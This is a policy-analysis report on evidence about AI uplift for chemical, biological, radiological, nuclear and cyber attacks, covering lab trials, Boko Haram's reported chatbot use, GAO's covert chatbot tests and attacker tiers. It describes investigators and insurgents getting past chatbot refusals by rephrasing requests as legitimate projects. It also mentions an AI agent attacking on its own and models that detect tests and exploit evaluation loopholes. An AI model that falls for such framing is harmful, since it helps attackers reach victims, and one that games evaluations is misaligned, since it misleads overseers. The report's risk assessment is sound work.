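An attacker can run a cyberattack from a keyboard, but a physical weapon also requires materials, equipment and someone who can handle them. Good advice from a chatbot may do little for someone who cannot carry it out. The largest laboratory trial to test this gave AI to novices in 2025 and found no clear benefit. The best evidence that AI may have helped people kill comes from an insurgency in Nigeria, whose fighters used it for bombs, captured weapons and motorcycle assaults.

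### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial. It modelled reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus that is common in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates. About half studied a biological science, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

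Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring genetic material. The middle three made up the core sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

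The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned the groups. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
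| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row is the main result, and the difference is far from statistically significant. If one more person in the AI group had finished, the two rates would have been almost identical. AI may have helped with growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates on this task fell just short of statistical significance among all participants but reached it among regular attenders.

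The AI group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results, because anyone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps. But it does suggest that AI helped people get started.

### Why the trial could miss a useful effect

When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Subject experts and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Only nine people finished, so there was very little data for comparing the groups.

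If AI doubled the odds of finishing, the completion rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting that difference. If AI tripled the odds, the rate would be about 17%, and the trial would still miss the effect roughly one time in four.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might instead lower the success rate, though they put the probability that it helps at 85.5%. They added this analysis after the trial, so it is more tentative than one planned in advance.

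Their estimate for the core sequence was similar, at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Among 1,000 novices like these, about 66 would finish with the internet alone. The central estimate implies that about 21 more would finish with AI, but the interval runs from 20 fewer to 89 more.

The trial is better at ruling out a large effect. If mid-2025 models had made novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical task, the results would probably have looked very different. This matters because AI had already shown large effects on written tasks, for example in the study of virus-recovery protocols.

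The completion rates do not apply directly to a real attacker. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately instead of carrying the product of one into the next. The researchers had also simplified the DNA work. But five people completed the core sequence with no AI and no teacher, so some novices can do this work without hands-on training if someone else supplies the laboratory.

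The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include some of the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began, which would have made it hard to switch to a more favourable one afterwards.

### What held the novices back

The models' mistakes were one obstacle. In the DNA task, models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group did, but the two groups were about equally likely to request the right ones.

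Hands-on skill was another. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A person trying to handle cells without contaminating them may learn more by watching someone do it than by reading a description.

In the AI group, 40% of people never uploaded an image, although a picture is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly better at growing cells. Over the weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

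Newer models could remove some of these obstacles more easily than others. A model that makes fewer sequence errors would help directly with the DNA task, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems released since the trial make fewer of them. It is less clear that better text answers would teach someone to handle cells. A system that used a camera to correct people as they worked might, but the trial did not test one.

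The trial also provides little evidence even about the models available at its end, because participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. People have since had more practice with AI, and developers have given models better tools. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. The trial is the best evidence on hands-on work in mid-2025, but it offers little reassurance about a model released in late 2026.

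### Attack plans for four kinds of weapon

Researchers can test many more people if nobody has to enter a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. A radiological weapon spreads radiation without a nuclear explosion.

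In the first three scenarios, a lone attacker with $7,500 wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear scenario, a smuggler with $75,000 had to acquire and move nuclear material, so that scenario did not test whether AI could help someone build a nuclear bomb.

The researchers divided the participants in each domain into three groups. One used only the internet, another used an unreleased Amazon model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model in a second session. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

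This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. However, nobody revised a plan without AI. People often improve their work when they return to it, so some of the third group's gains could have come from the extra time. This problem does not affect the comparison between people who started with AI and people who started without it.

Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard.

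| Domain | Material uplift | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon, with AI | Estimated chance of mass casualties, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 11% | 11% |
| Biological | No | 7% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | Yes | 23% | 21% |
| Nuclear smuggling | No | 8% | Not assessed |

The percentages are the specialists' average ratings. Where the technical and operational panels differed, the table gives the lower average. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so 23% is an informed opinion rather than a measured success rate.

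The other three results are easy to misread because the 10% rule requires a gain of at least 10 percentage points, however low the starting figure. If AI raised the estimated chance of delivering a biological weapon from 2% to 11%, a plan would be more than five times as likely to work, but the nine-point gain would not count. A rule based on ratios would catch that case but might miss others. In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, for example, AI raised scores by 38 points, which would pass Amazon's size threshold but fell short of the fivefold increase that Anthropic had chosen as a sign of significant risk. Companies can therefore disagree about whether a model provides uplift even when they agree about its effect.

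The study also shows why good explanations are weak evidence of danger. Specialists judged the model's instruction at least as good as an expert's in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. In the chemical cases, the internet may already have supplied much of what the model could explain, or the planners may have needed something other than explanation.

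Amazon trained the model to resist the kinds of request that had produced uplift, updated its filters and tested the model again. Gupta and colleagues report that the model then stayed below the thresholds. Amazon was testing its own product, but this is a good example of a trial leading to a specific change before release.

### Known weapons and novel ones

Developers must decide how to protect a new model long before anyone can run an eight-week laboratory trial of it. Anthropic now uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, much like the threshold behind the company's precautions for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic found that its models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

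The CB-1 finding goes further than Anthropic's position in May 2025 that it could not rule the danger out. The finding need not conflict with the laboratory trial, because the models were about a year newer than those in the trial, and a developer can conclude that a model would provide significant help without watching a novice finish the work. But the finding is still a judgement, and the trial is a reason to be careful about inferring practical success from a model's good answers.

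Novice trials provide almost no evidence about CB-2, because the people most likely to develop a novel weapon are skilled scientists with money and equipment. They can recognise a model's mistakes and already know how to handle cells, so a model that fails to help beginners could still save these scientists months of work. A relevant trial would give such a team a difficult but harmless research problem, with and without AI.

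The alleged ricin plot in India, which Casper mentioned, involves a known poison, so it belongs with CB-1. To show that AI made a difference, investigators would need to establish what the suspects produced, what they learned from a model, and whether they had already found that information elsewhere.

### How Boko Haram used AI

The evidence about AI and conventional weapons is more detailed. Antonia Juelich, who studies technology and terrorism at the University of Cambridge, conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from both main factions, one of which is Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). In her study, published in July 2026, Juelich challenged the view that jihadist groups were slow to adopt AI and used it mostly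 for propaganda.

The former members said they had used AI since 2023. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that the factions had units dedicated to AI and trained people to use chatbots. These units had their own subscriptions and answered questions from fighters. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* reports that instructors from countries including Iraq and Afghanistan taught them how to phrase requests and get around safeguards.

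In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich reports that the fighters wanted help with captured weapons, more lethal bombs, new tactics, their own security and the study of failed attacks. Former members also told her that AI was important in learning to use drones as weapons.

In one case, AI helped with a single step of a plan and people did the rest. After a trench stopped an assault on a military base, fighters wanted their motorcycles to jump over such obstacles. *Boko Haram Uses AI to Make Bombs, Plot Operations* (Aleke, 2026) quotes a former commander who said the idea came from a film. The group gave a chatbot details of the motorcycles and the distance, and it suggested how to proceed. Mechanics then altered the motorcycles, and the fighters practised.

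Another former member said that his group had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60, but learned with the help of AI that sending only 20 sometimes made sense. If so, AI may have made the attacks more efficient, although the group's foreign instructors could have taught it the same lesson.

Juelich has studied the group for almost a decade, and several people described a similar system of units and training, so it is unlikely that one boastful commander invented the story. The interviews are much weaker evidence that the advice worked. One former commander told her, "Trial and error can kill you," while AI "gives you accuracy", but she could not interview anyone killed by a chatbot's mistake. Former members might also credit AI with improvements that came from experience, better equipment or the instructors.

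Aleke reports that OpenAI told The New York Times such use violated its policies, while Google and Anthropic pointed to their models' protections. The former members said they often got around the restrictions by presenting their requests as legitimate projects. The restrictions may therefore be much less effective against an organisation that trains people to evade them than against a careless user.

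Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that AI was more likely to be a "force multiplier" than to produce new kinds of attack or weapon. That fits the examples well, since most concern things that armed groups already did, such as making bombs and planning raids. However, Juelich argues that small gains can add up to a new capability, and former members said this had happened with drones.

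Her article also mentions that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, used Claude Code instead of a human engineer to write guidance software for a rocket. The code alone is only a partial capability, because software that looks complete can still fail in flight and a guided rocket also needs hardware. But this help could matter to an armed group that already has rockets and lacks programmers. Anthropic's researchers found that, on some military and intelligence tasks, models could do work that had previously required scarce, highly trained experts.

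### Government investigators and four chatbots

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan attacks. Investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to plan a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to plan an attack on the electricity grid. GAO released its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), on 18 November, but did not publish the prompts or reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

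All four chatbots' safeguards responded, for example by refusing requests, but the investigators got past them with common techniques and obtained information for an attack from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. They then checked the information as far as they safely could through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. A bomb squad commander said one of the explosive devices would detonate, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*.

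The plans still contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a proposed date that did not match a scheduled event. Kevin Walsh, who directed the work at GAO, told Cybernews that the two chatbots given the bombing scenario were "free of hallucinations". But in GAO's results, only those two suggested exact dates, so the wrong date must have come from one of them. Walsh may have been referring only to the instructions for the explosives.

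GAO did not compare people who had AI with people who had only the internet. Anthropic raised this in its response, and GAO agreed that the comparison would be useful but said that measuring a speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. The 12-hour figure is hard to interpret without it, because a skilled investigator with a search engine might have taken the same time or much longer. The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, tested three AI platforms and found that the information they gave was probably available through ordinary research (*An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning*).

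The investigators also contributed to the plans, drawing on outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. OpenAI complained that GAO's report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added. This matters because a novice would lack the investigators' experience. GAO answered that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack, which is true but does not show how much of the plan came from ChatGPT.

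The tests are much better evidence about safeguards. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* describes a discussion with one company about more than 300 of GAO's prompts. Company representatives said that about a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections towards something safer. But an attacker needs only a few useful answers. If each request has an independent 1% chance of getting one, someone who makes 300 requests has a

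1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of getting at least one. Companies can reduce this risk by watching for suspicious patterns across a conversation and suspending the account. In GAO's tests, one company did suspend an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested how ten chatbots respond when a user's messages contain clues to a violent motive. Eight helped in more than half of their responses, while Claude refused more often than it helped and discouraged violence in 76% of its responses, according to ASIS International. Since GAO got past Claude's safeguards too, a high refusal rate seems to offer more protection against impulsive people than against patient ones, which is still useful because some violent people are impulsive.

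Chatbots also change quickly. GAO tested the consumer versions available in spring 2026, including Claude 4 and the GPT-5 series, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*. OpenAI later reran the prompts behind 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra. It said the new model refused the prompts behind the three original responses that had fallen short of the company's policies, and generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives. GAO did not verify this. Repeating old prompts is also an easy test of a new safeguard, because a real attacker would reword a refused prompt.

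### Whether conventional violence was the first lethal use

If the former Boko Haram members are right about how they used AI, people have very probably died in attacks that it helped to prepare. Some of those attacks could date from 2023, well before Anthropic first reported an extortion campaign run with a coding agent. No known biological attack has involved AI. The first lethal use of AI is therefore most likely to be in conventional violence, although no public record identifies a particular attack or victim.

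It is harder to tell whether AI made any of those attacks possible or more deadly. Boko Haram had been killing people for more than a decade before ChatGPT existed. Even in the motorcycle case, where the group failed, consulted a chatbot and then changed its methods, a mechanic or an online video might have helped just as much.

Better evidence would start with the AI companies' records, which could show when a group asked for help and what it received. Researchers could then compare its attacks before and after with those of a similar group that did not use AI. Suppose the first group's attacks killed an average of four people before it adopted AI and six afterwards, while the second group's average rose from four to five. The estimated effect of AI would be

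(6 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 1 death per attack,

or half of the increase that a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest. Even this estimate could be wrong if the first group had also captured better weapons or hired new instructors in the same period. Separating those causes would be difficult for Boko Haram, because the instructors arrived with the training in AI.

Juelich herself says that the known cases have not yet reached the scale of the mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts warn about. Such an attack might not be recorded under the laws in California and New York. If a person used a chatbot's advice to build and plant a conventional bomb that killed 200 people, the attack would pass the laws' casualty threshold but probably meet none of their conditions on what the model must have done.

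## Explanations for the order, and reasons to doubt it

By late 2026, AI agents had done most of the work in several real intrusions, while no known biological attack had involved AI. The usual explanation for cyber's lead is that hacking is easier for AI to learn and do because the work is digital, software can check the results, programming skill carries over, and attackers can easily try again after a failure. If that is right, the lead should last until laboratory work changes. If cyber only appears to lead because of which capabilities people test, want to use or block, the lead could disappear quickly or may never have existed.

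### Attacks that need no laboratory

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) compares hacking with other weapons. Making a biological weapon requires a laboratory and making a radiological one requires radioactive material, and governments can control access to both. An attacker can launch a cyberattack from a laptop and rent more computers if needed.

The evidence for this premise is good. The exploit_agent system that Google found could already launch attacks without human approval. In biology, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has bought materials or run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous pathogen.

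However, even if cyber offence is the first dangerous capability to arrive, another capability could cause a disaster sooner, because breaking into a computer does not always do serious harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the path to harm as less direct in cyber than in chemical or biological attacks, because the damage depends on the target. Taking over a shop's website may require the same technical work as taking over a hospital's network, but the attack on the hospital could do much more harm.

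### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the approaches that worked more likely. Murphy and Stone think this is easier for hacking because the task is entirely digital. Hacking attempts can also be tested faster. One computer could test a ten-second exploit 8,640 times a day, while one laboratory bench has room for about 180 two-day experiments a year, although a biologist can run many samples side by side.

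Reinforcement learning does seem to be behind much recent progress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports that participants at a July 2025 meeting of about 50 experts credited it, more than larger models, with big jumps in test scores on coding and problem-solving.

The premise is weaker for long attacks. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) points out that success in a cyber operation comes only after many steps, so it is hard to tell which of them contributed to it. If an untrained model has a 50% chance of completing each of ten steps, it will finish about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰) and have very few successes to learn from. The paper cites a survey in which only eight of more than 160 papers on security agents used reinforcement learning or preference-based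 training. AI companies may use these methods much more without publishing the details.

Developers can partly solve this by rewarding a model for each stage it completes. Stealth is harder to reward, because an intruder often doesn't find out that a defender has noticed something. That would help explain why GPT-6 Astra was so much weaker at evasion than at Irregular's other tasks.

Some biology also gives quick feedback. Software can mark a written answer about a failed experiment as easily as it can check an exploit, and models beat expert virologists on such questions in 2025. Laboratory work gives slow feedback, so this premise predicts early progress in biological knowledge and late progress in hands-on work, which is roughly what happened.

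### Programming skill

AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models good at programming. Murphy and Stone argue that skill at understanding and writing code carries over directly to finding and exploiting flaws, so a company could build a capable hacking model without meaning to. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) also see finding and exploiting flaws as similar to software development. The first model OpenAI treated as High for cyber, GPT-5.3-Codex, was designed mainly for programming, which fits this argument.

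Coding skill doesn't carry over completely to hacking, at least not at once. Zhuo and colleagues collected the best scores available in early February 2026. Agents completed 79% of the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 55% of the hacking challenges in CyBench. They scored 29% on CyberGym, where an agent has to trigger a flaw in a large software project. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gaps between these scores don't measure transfer precisely. The scores also went out of date quickly, since two months later Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had completed every CyBench task.

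Commercial investment also benefits domains other than cyber. Drug companies want AI that designs molecules and proteins, and some of that ability could carry over to weapons.

### What cheap retries are worth

Zhuo and colleagues argue that an AI agent doesn't have to be an expert hacker to be an effective attacker. If each attempt costs almost nothing, a criminal can fail nearly every time and still make a profit.

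Suppose an attempt has a 3% chance of success. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.97ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 3% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once is 95% over 100 attempts but only 9% over three. A hacker might easily make 100 attempts. Someone trying to produce a pathogen might manage only three, because each one uses up materials and weeks of work, and may attract attention. The hacker could therefore be much more likely to succeed eventually, even if both are equally likely to succeed on each attempt.

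Real attempts are less favourable to the hacker. A target that has resisted an exploit once may resist it every time. Suppose one target in ten is vulnerable, with a 30% chance of success per attempt, and the other nine are immune. The average chance on a first attempt is still 3%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on the same target falls to 10%. Defenders may also notice a failed attempt and shut the hacker out.

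| Assumption | Three attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt is independent | 9% | 95% |
| Each failure has a 5% chance of ending the attack | 8% | 38% |
| Each failure has a 20% chance of ending the attack | 7% | 13% |
| Only one target in ten is vulnerable | 7% | 10% |

Under the last three assumptions, the hacker loses most of the advantage of retrying. But all three are about a hacker who keeps attacking the same target. The attacker Zhuo and colleagues have in mind wants as much profit as possible from many victims and doesn't care who they are. If that attacker tries 100 different targets once each, the chance of at least one success returns to 95%, and one company shutting the attacker out doesn't protect the next. The ease of retrying is therefore a good reason to expect AI-driven crime early, but a much weaker reason to expect an early break-in at one well-defended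 ministry.

### Whether tests favour cyber

Cyber could also seem ahead because its progress is easier to see. Evaluators can run a new model through a cyber range as soon as they have access to it. By contrast, the laboratory trial with 153 novices took eight weeks, and by the time its results appeared, newer models had replaced most of the ones tested. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* predicts that dangerous biological ability will emerge along a spectrum with no single clear threshold, which makes it harder to measure. The difficulty is real, though SecureBio has an interest in emphasising it because it develops biological tests and wants governments to support more of them.

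Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests in either domain could miss a dangerous ability before release.

However, the evidence for cyber's lead goes beyond tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update published that October, found that performance in cyber tests was already translating into real-world effects, both helpful and harmful. Intrusions reported since then support this.

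A fair comparison would have one group complete a harmless laboratory project from start to finish and a similar group attack a simulated network, then repeat both trials with each generation of models. If AI helped both groups about equally, the apparent lead of cyber offence would have come from how the capabilities were measured. If it helped only the group attacking the network, the lead would be real, at least for people with that level of skill. The trials should include people with relevant training as well as novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

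### Who wants to attack

Many people make money from hacking, but hardly anyone would gain from an epidemic. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) gives the usual reasons for restraint: biological weapons inspire disgust, can rebound on whoever uses them, and are subject to a strong international norm created by the Biological Weapons Convention. Even the Soviet Union, which had a massive biological weapons programme, never used those weapons in an operation.

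Far more people may want to hack than to start an epidemic, which could explain the lack of biological attacks even if AI were equally useful for both. Suppose AI enables one would-be attacker in 1,000 to succeed. If 100,000 people want to hack, about 100 will succeed because of AI. If ten people want to start an epidemic, there is a 99% chance that none will succeed.

The War on the Rocks article says this explanation is partly outdated because AI has made the knowledge needed for a biological weapon much easier to obtain. Its claim that the knowledge threshold has "collapsed" is stronger than the trials support, since most novices with AI still failed in the laboratory.

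There are some signs of interest in biological misuse. Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) mentions five cases disclosed by Anthropic in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Some of these requests appear to have come from state laboratories, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. Hiding a location is suspicious, but a scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude would have an innocent reason to do it.

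Motive affects how many people attack, but it can't explain a gap in test results, because evaluators give the model its goal. The most useful evidence would be how far people get when they try. If would-be biological attackers who use AI keep failing at the same practical steps, they lack the capability. If most of them get close, the main protection has been that few people want to attack. There are too few known attempts to estimate the success rate yet.

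### Whether refusals hide biological ability

Developers may also have blocked biological misuse more strictly than cyber misuse. When Anthropic introduced its strongest protections in 2025, its classifiers covered only biological weapons, so they didn't block requests for help with exploits.

SecureBio combines several biology tests into a Bio Capabilities Index. Some newer models score lower on it than older models from the same family because they refuse risky tasks. Safeguards can therefore make a model look less capable than it is, but SecureBio doesn't compare biological refusals with cyber ones, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the two fields refusals explain.

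Refusals can't be the main reason for the weak results in the laboratory trial, because the AI companies had switched off the safety classifiers for it. Refusals might hide more of what models can do in planning tasks, since Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, also run without safeguards, found a much larger benefit than the laboratory trial did.

Researchers can separate the explanations by testing both domains with safeguards off. Open-weight models will eventually provide a less controlled test, because users can remove their safeguards. If biological misuse stays rare and unsuccessful after open-weight models match the models that developers now restrict, refusals probably weren't holding it back. But a lack of motive could produce the same result, so investigators would again need to know how far any attempts got.

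### What AI adds for existing hackers

A model can complete a whole attack and still add little if the attacker could have carried it out without AI. At the July 2025 meeting, participants described attackers' use of AI as incremental. One said that criminals already made plenty of money without AI and had little reason to replace tools that worked. The meeting was a month before Anthropic reported the extortion campaign run with Claude Code, so these comments are better evidence about early adoption than about 2026.

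Murphy and Stone think a shortage of skilled labour limited the number of attacks. There were far more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them, partly because well-paid software jobs drew skilled people away from crime. They cite a 2017 study in which turning a flaw into a working exploit took about three weeks on average. If Murphy and Stone are right, even AI that is only as good as existing hackers could lead to many more attacks by making their skills much more plentiful.

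*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by IAPS, an AI policy think tank, identifies finding unknown flaws as Mythos Preview's most significant advance. Finding such flaws had long been slow, manual and expensive. AI may therefore help most with tasks where experts were scarcest, and much less with routine phishing.

If AI only replaces labour, criminals will spend less on each attack but won't attack more often or reach harder targets. If AI also adds to what criminals can do, we would expect small groups to attack more organisations and people to exploit flaws sooner after publication. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that the time available to fix a published flaw had fallen to days in some cases. Ordinary automation could also have contributed, so a trial that randomly assigned hackers to work with or without AI would be more convincing.

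### How biology could catch up

The retry calculation suggests that biological misuse could catch up with cyber offence if attackers made many more attempts or if each attempt became much more likely to work.

Specialised design models are already improving the odds for some tasks. These models learn from biological data such as DNA sequences, while chatbots learn mainly from text. Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, considers them more important than chatbots for designing biological products. He gives the example of proteins designed to bind to a chosen target. In 2022 about one design in 1,000 worked, and by 2025 about half did. The average number of designs needed for one success therefore fell from 1,000 to two, and three independent attempts would now succeed

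1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88%

of the time. A small team can make progress at that rate without a large budget. However, a protein that binds to its target is a long way from a weapon, and the other steps may be no easier than before.

In August 2026 scientists announced that they had used AI to create viruses that had never existed in nature. Kaelber thinks the tools can help moderately skilled people change existing viruses in dangerous ways, but can't invent a new kind of virus or let anyone manufacture one without access to the biology supply chain. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, told The New York Times that chatbots had so far affected biological risk relatively little, but that specialised models could change this. Both views suggest that biology will catch up for people who already have laboratories and some training before it does for novices.

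Automated laboratories, where machines carry out written instructions, and contract laboratories, which run experiments for paying customers, could both reduce the need for hands-on skill. Either would let someone start physical work from a computer, removing part of cyber's advantage. Automation could also make attempts cheaper and feedback faster.

There is still little evidence that AI and automated laboratories can make up for a lack of hands-on skill. SecureBio's index includes a test of writing code to run laboratory machines, and overall scores have risen, but good code doesn't guarantee a successful experiment. Contract laboratories also have staff who can question customers or refuse orders. A harmless trial could test whether remote users with AI and an automated laboratory can complete work that novices failed to do by hand. If they did, the lack of hands-on skill would no longer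 be a good reason to expect biological misuse to come later.

### How 272 experts rank the dangers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and considered 24 risks from AI. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, before any model had completed AISI's main cyber range.

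One of the 24 risks was the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Experts gave it a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Only "dangerous capabilities", which also covers accidents and AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, had a higher estimate, at 21.5%, a negligible difference. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%. When experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk.

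These percentages are probably less reliable than the ranking. The participants were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and some had volunteered for the study. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts.

The study gives a reason to prioritise weapons and cyberattacks, but it can't show which will come first. It puts hacking in the same category as biological, chemical and autonomous weapons, so an expert worried only about pandemics and one worried only about power cuts could have given the same answer. It also covers a single five-year period, so an expert who expected a catastrophic cyberattack in 2026 would have counted it the same way as one who expected it in 2029. To survey experts about timing, researchers would have to ask separately when AI will be able to carry out a cyberattack and a biological attack, and specify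 the same kind of attacker for both.

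## How attackers and defenders are affected

An AI system that can find flaws in software is useful both to attackers and to the companies that maintain the software. Which side gains more depends on who finds a flaw first, how quickly attackers can exploit it and how long users take to install the fix. Attackers exploited more flaws in 2026 than in 2025, and most of the increase seems to have come from flaws that software makers had already announced.

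### Novices, criminals and states

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti (2026) sort attackers into five tiers by the largest operation each could mount. The numbers of attackers are rough because they come from a small survey.

| Attackers | Largest operation they could mount | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
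| Hobbyist hackers | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 | About 1 million |
| Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Well-known criminal groups and well-resourced terrorist organisations | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | 100 to 1,000 |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 10 to 50 |
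| States such as the US, China and Russia | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | About 5 |

The lower tiers have so many people that even a small gain there could matter. If AI raised 1% of hobbyists to the level of individual professionals, it would add 10,000 people to a group that now has between 10,000 and 100,000.

Novices have the most skill to gain, but there is still little evidence of how much they have gained. One sign is the FBI's claim that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complicated operations. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes a log, recovered by researchers, of an AI agent that chose targets, assessed their flaws and launched exploits after a single human prompt. A novice could have written that prompt, but ordinary good configuration on the targets stopped the agent, and a novice might not have known what to do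 next.

AI mainly helps criminal groups attack faster and reach more targets. They already know how to turn access into money, so they can profit from each extra break-in. According to TechInformed, the security company CrowdStrike found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they broke into to another, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. These figures cover criminals with and without AI, so they are better evidence of how little time defenders have than of how much AI contributed.

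In "LLMjacking", criminals use a victim's account with an AI provider and leave the victim with the bill. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) reports that this and related crimes have led to fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and total losses of $1 million in some cases.

States have the least skill to gain from AI because they already employ experts, but it could save them a lot of labour and help them time their attacks better. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that cyberattacks played only a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. A sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which makes it hard to coordinate with military operations. A government whose AI could prepare such an attack in days would have many more chances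 to use one. Rediff reports that suspected espionage groups, including some with links to China, have already experimented with their own automated attack frameworks.

| | Skill | Speed | Number of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Potentially the largest gain, but few confirmed cases | Hours, if the tool works | Many weakly defended ones |
| Criminal groups | Moderate gain | Large gain, with some campaigns taking hours | Large gain, with hundreds of victims in one campaign |
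| States | Small gain | Potentially large, if AI shortens planning | More at once, though spies who need stealth gain less |

### How soon open-weight models catch up

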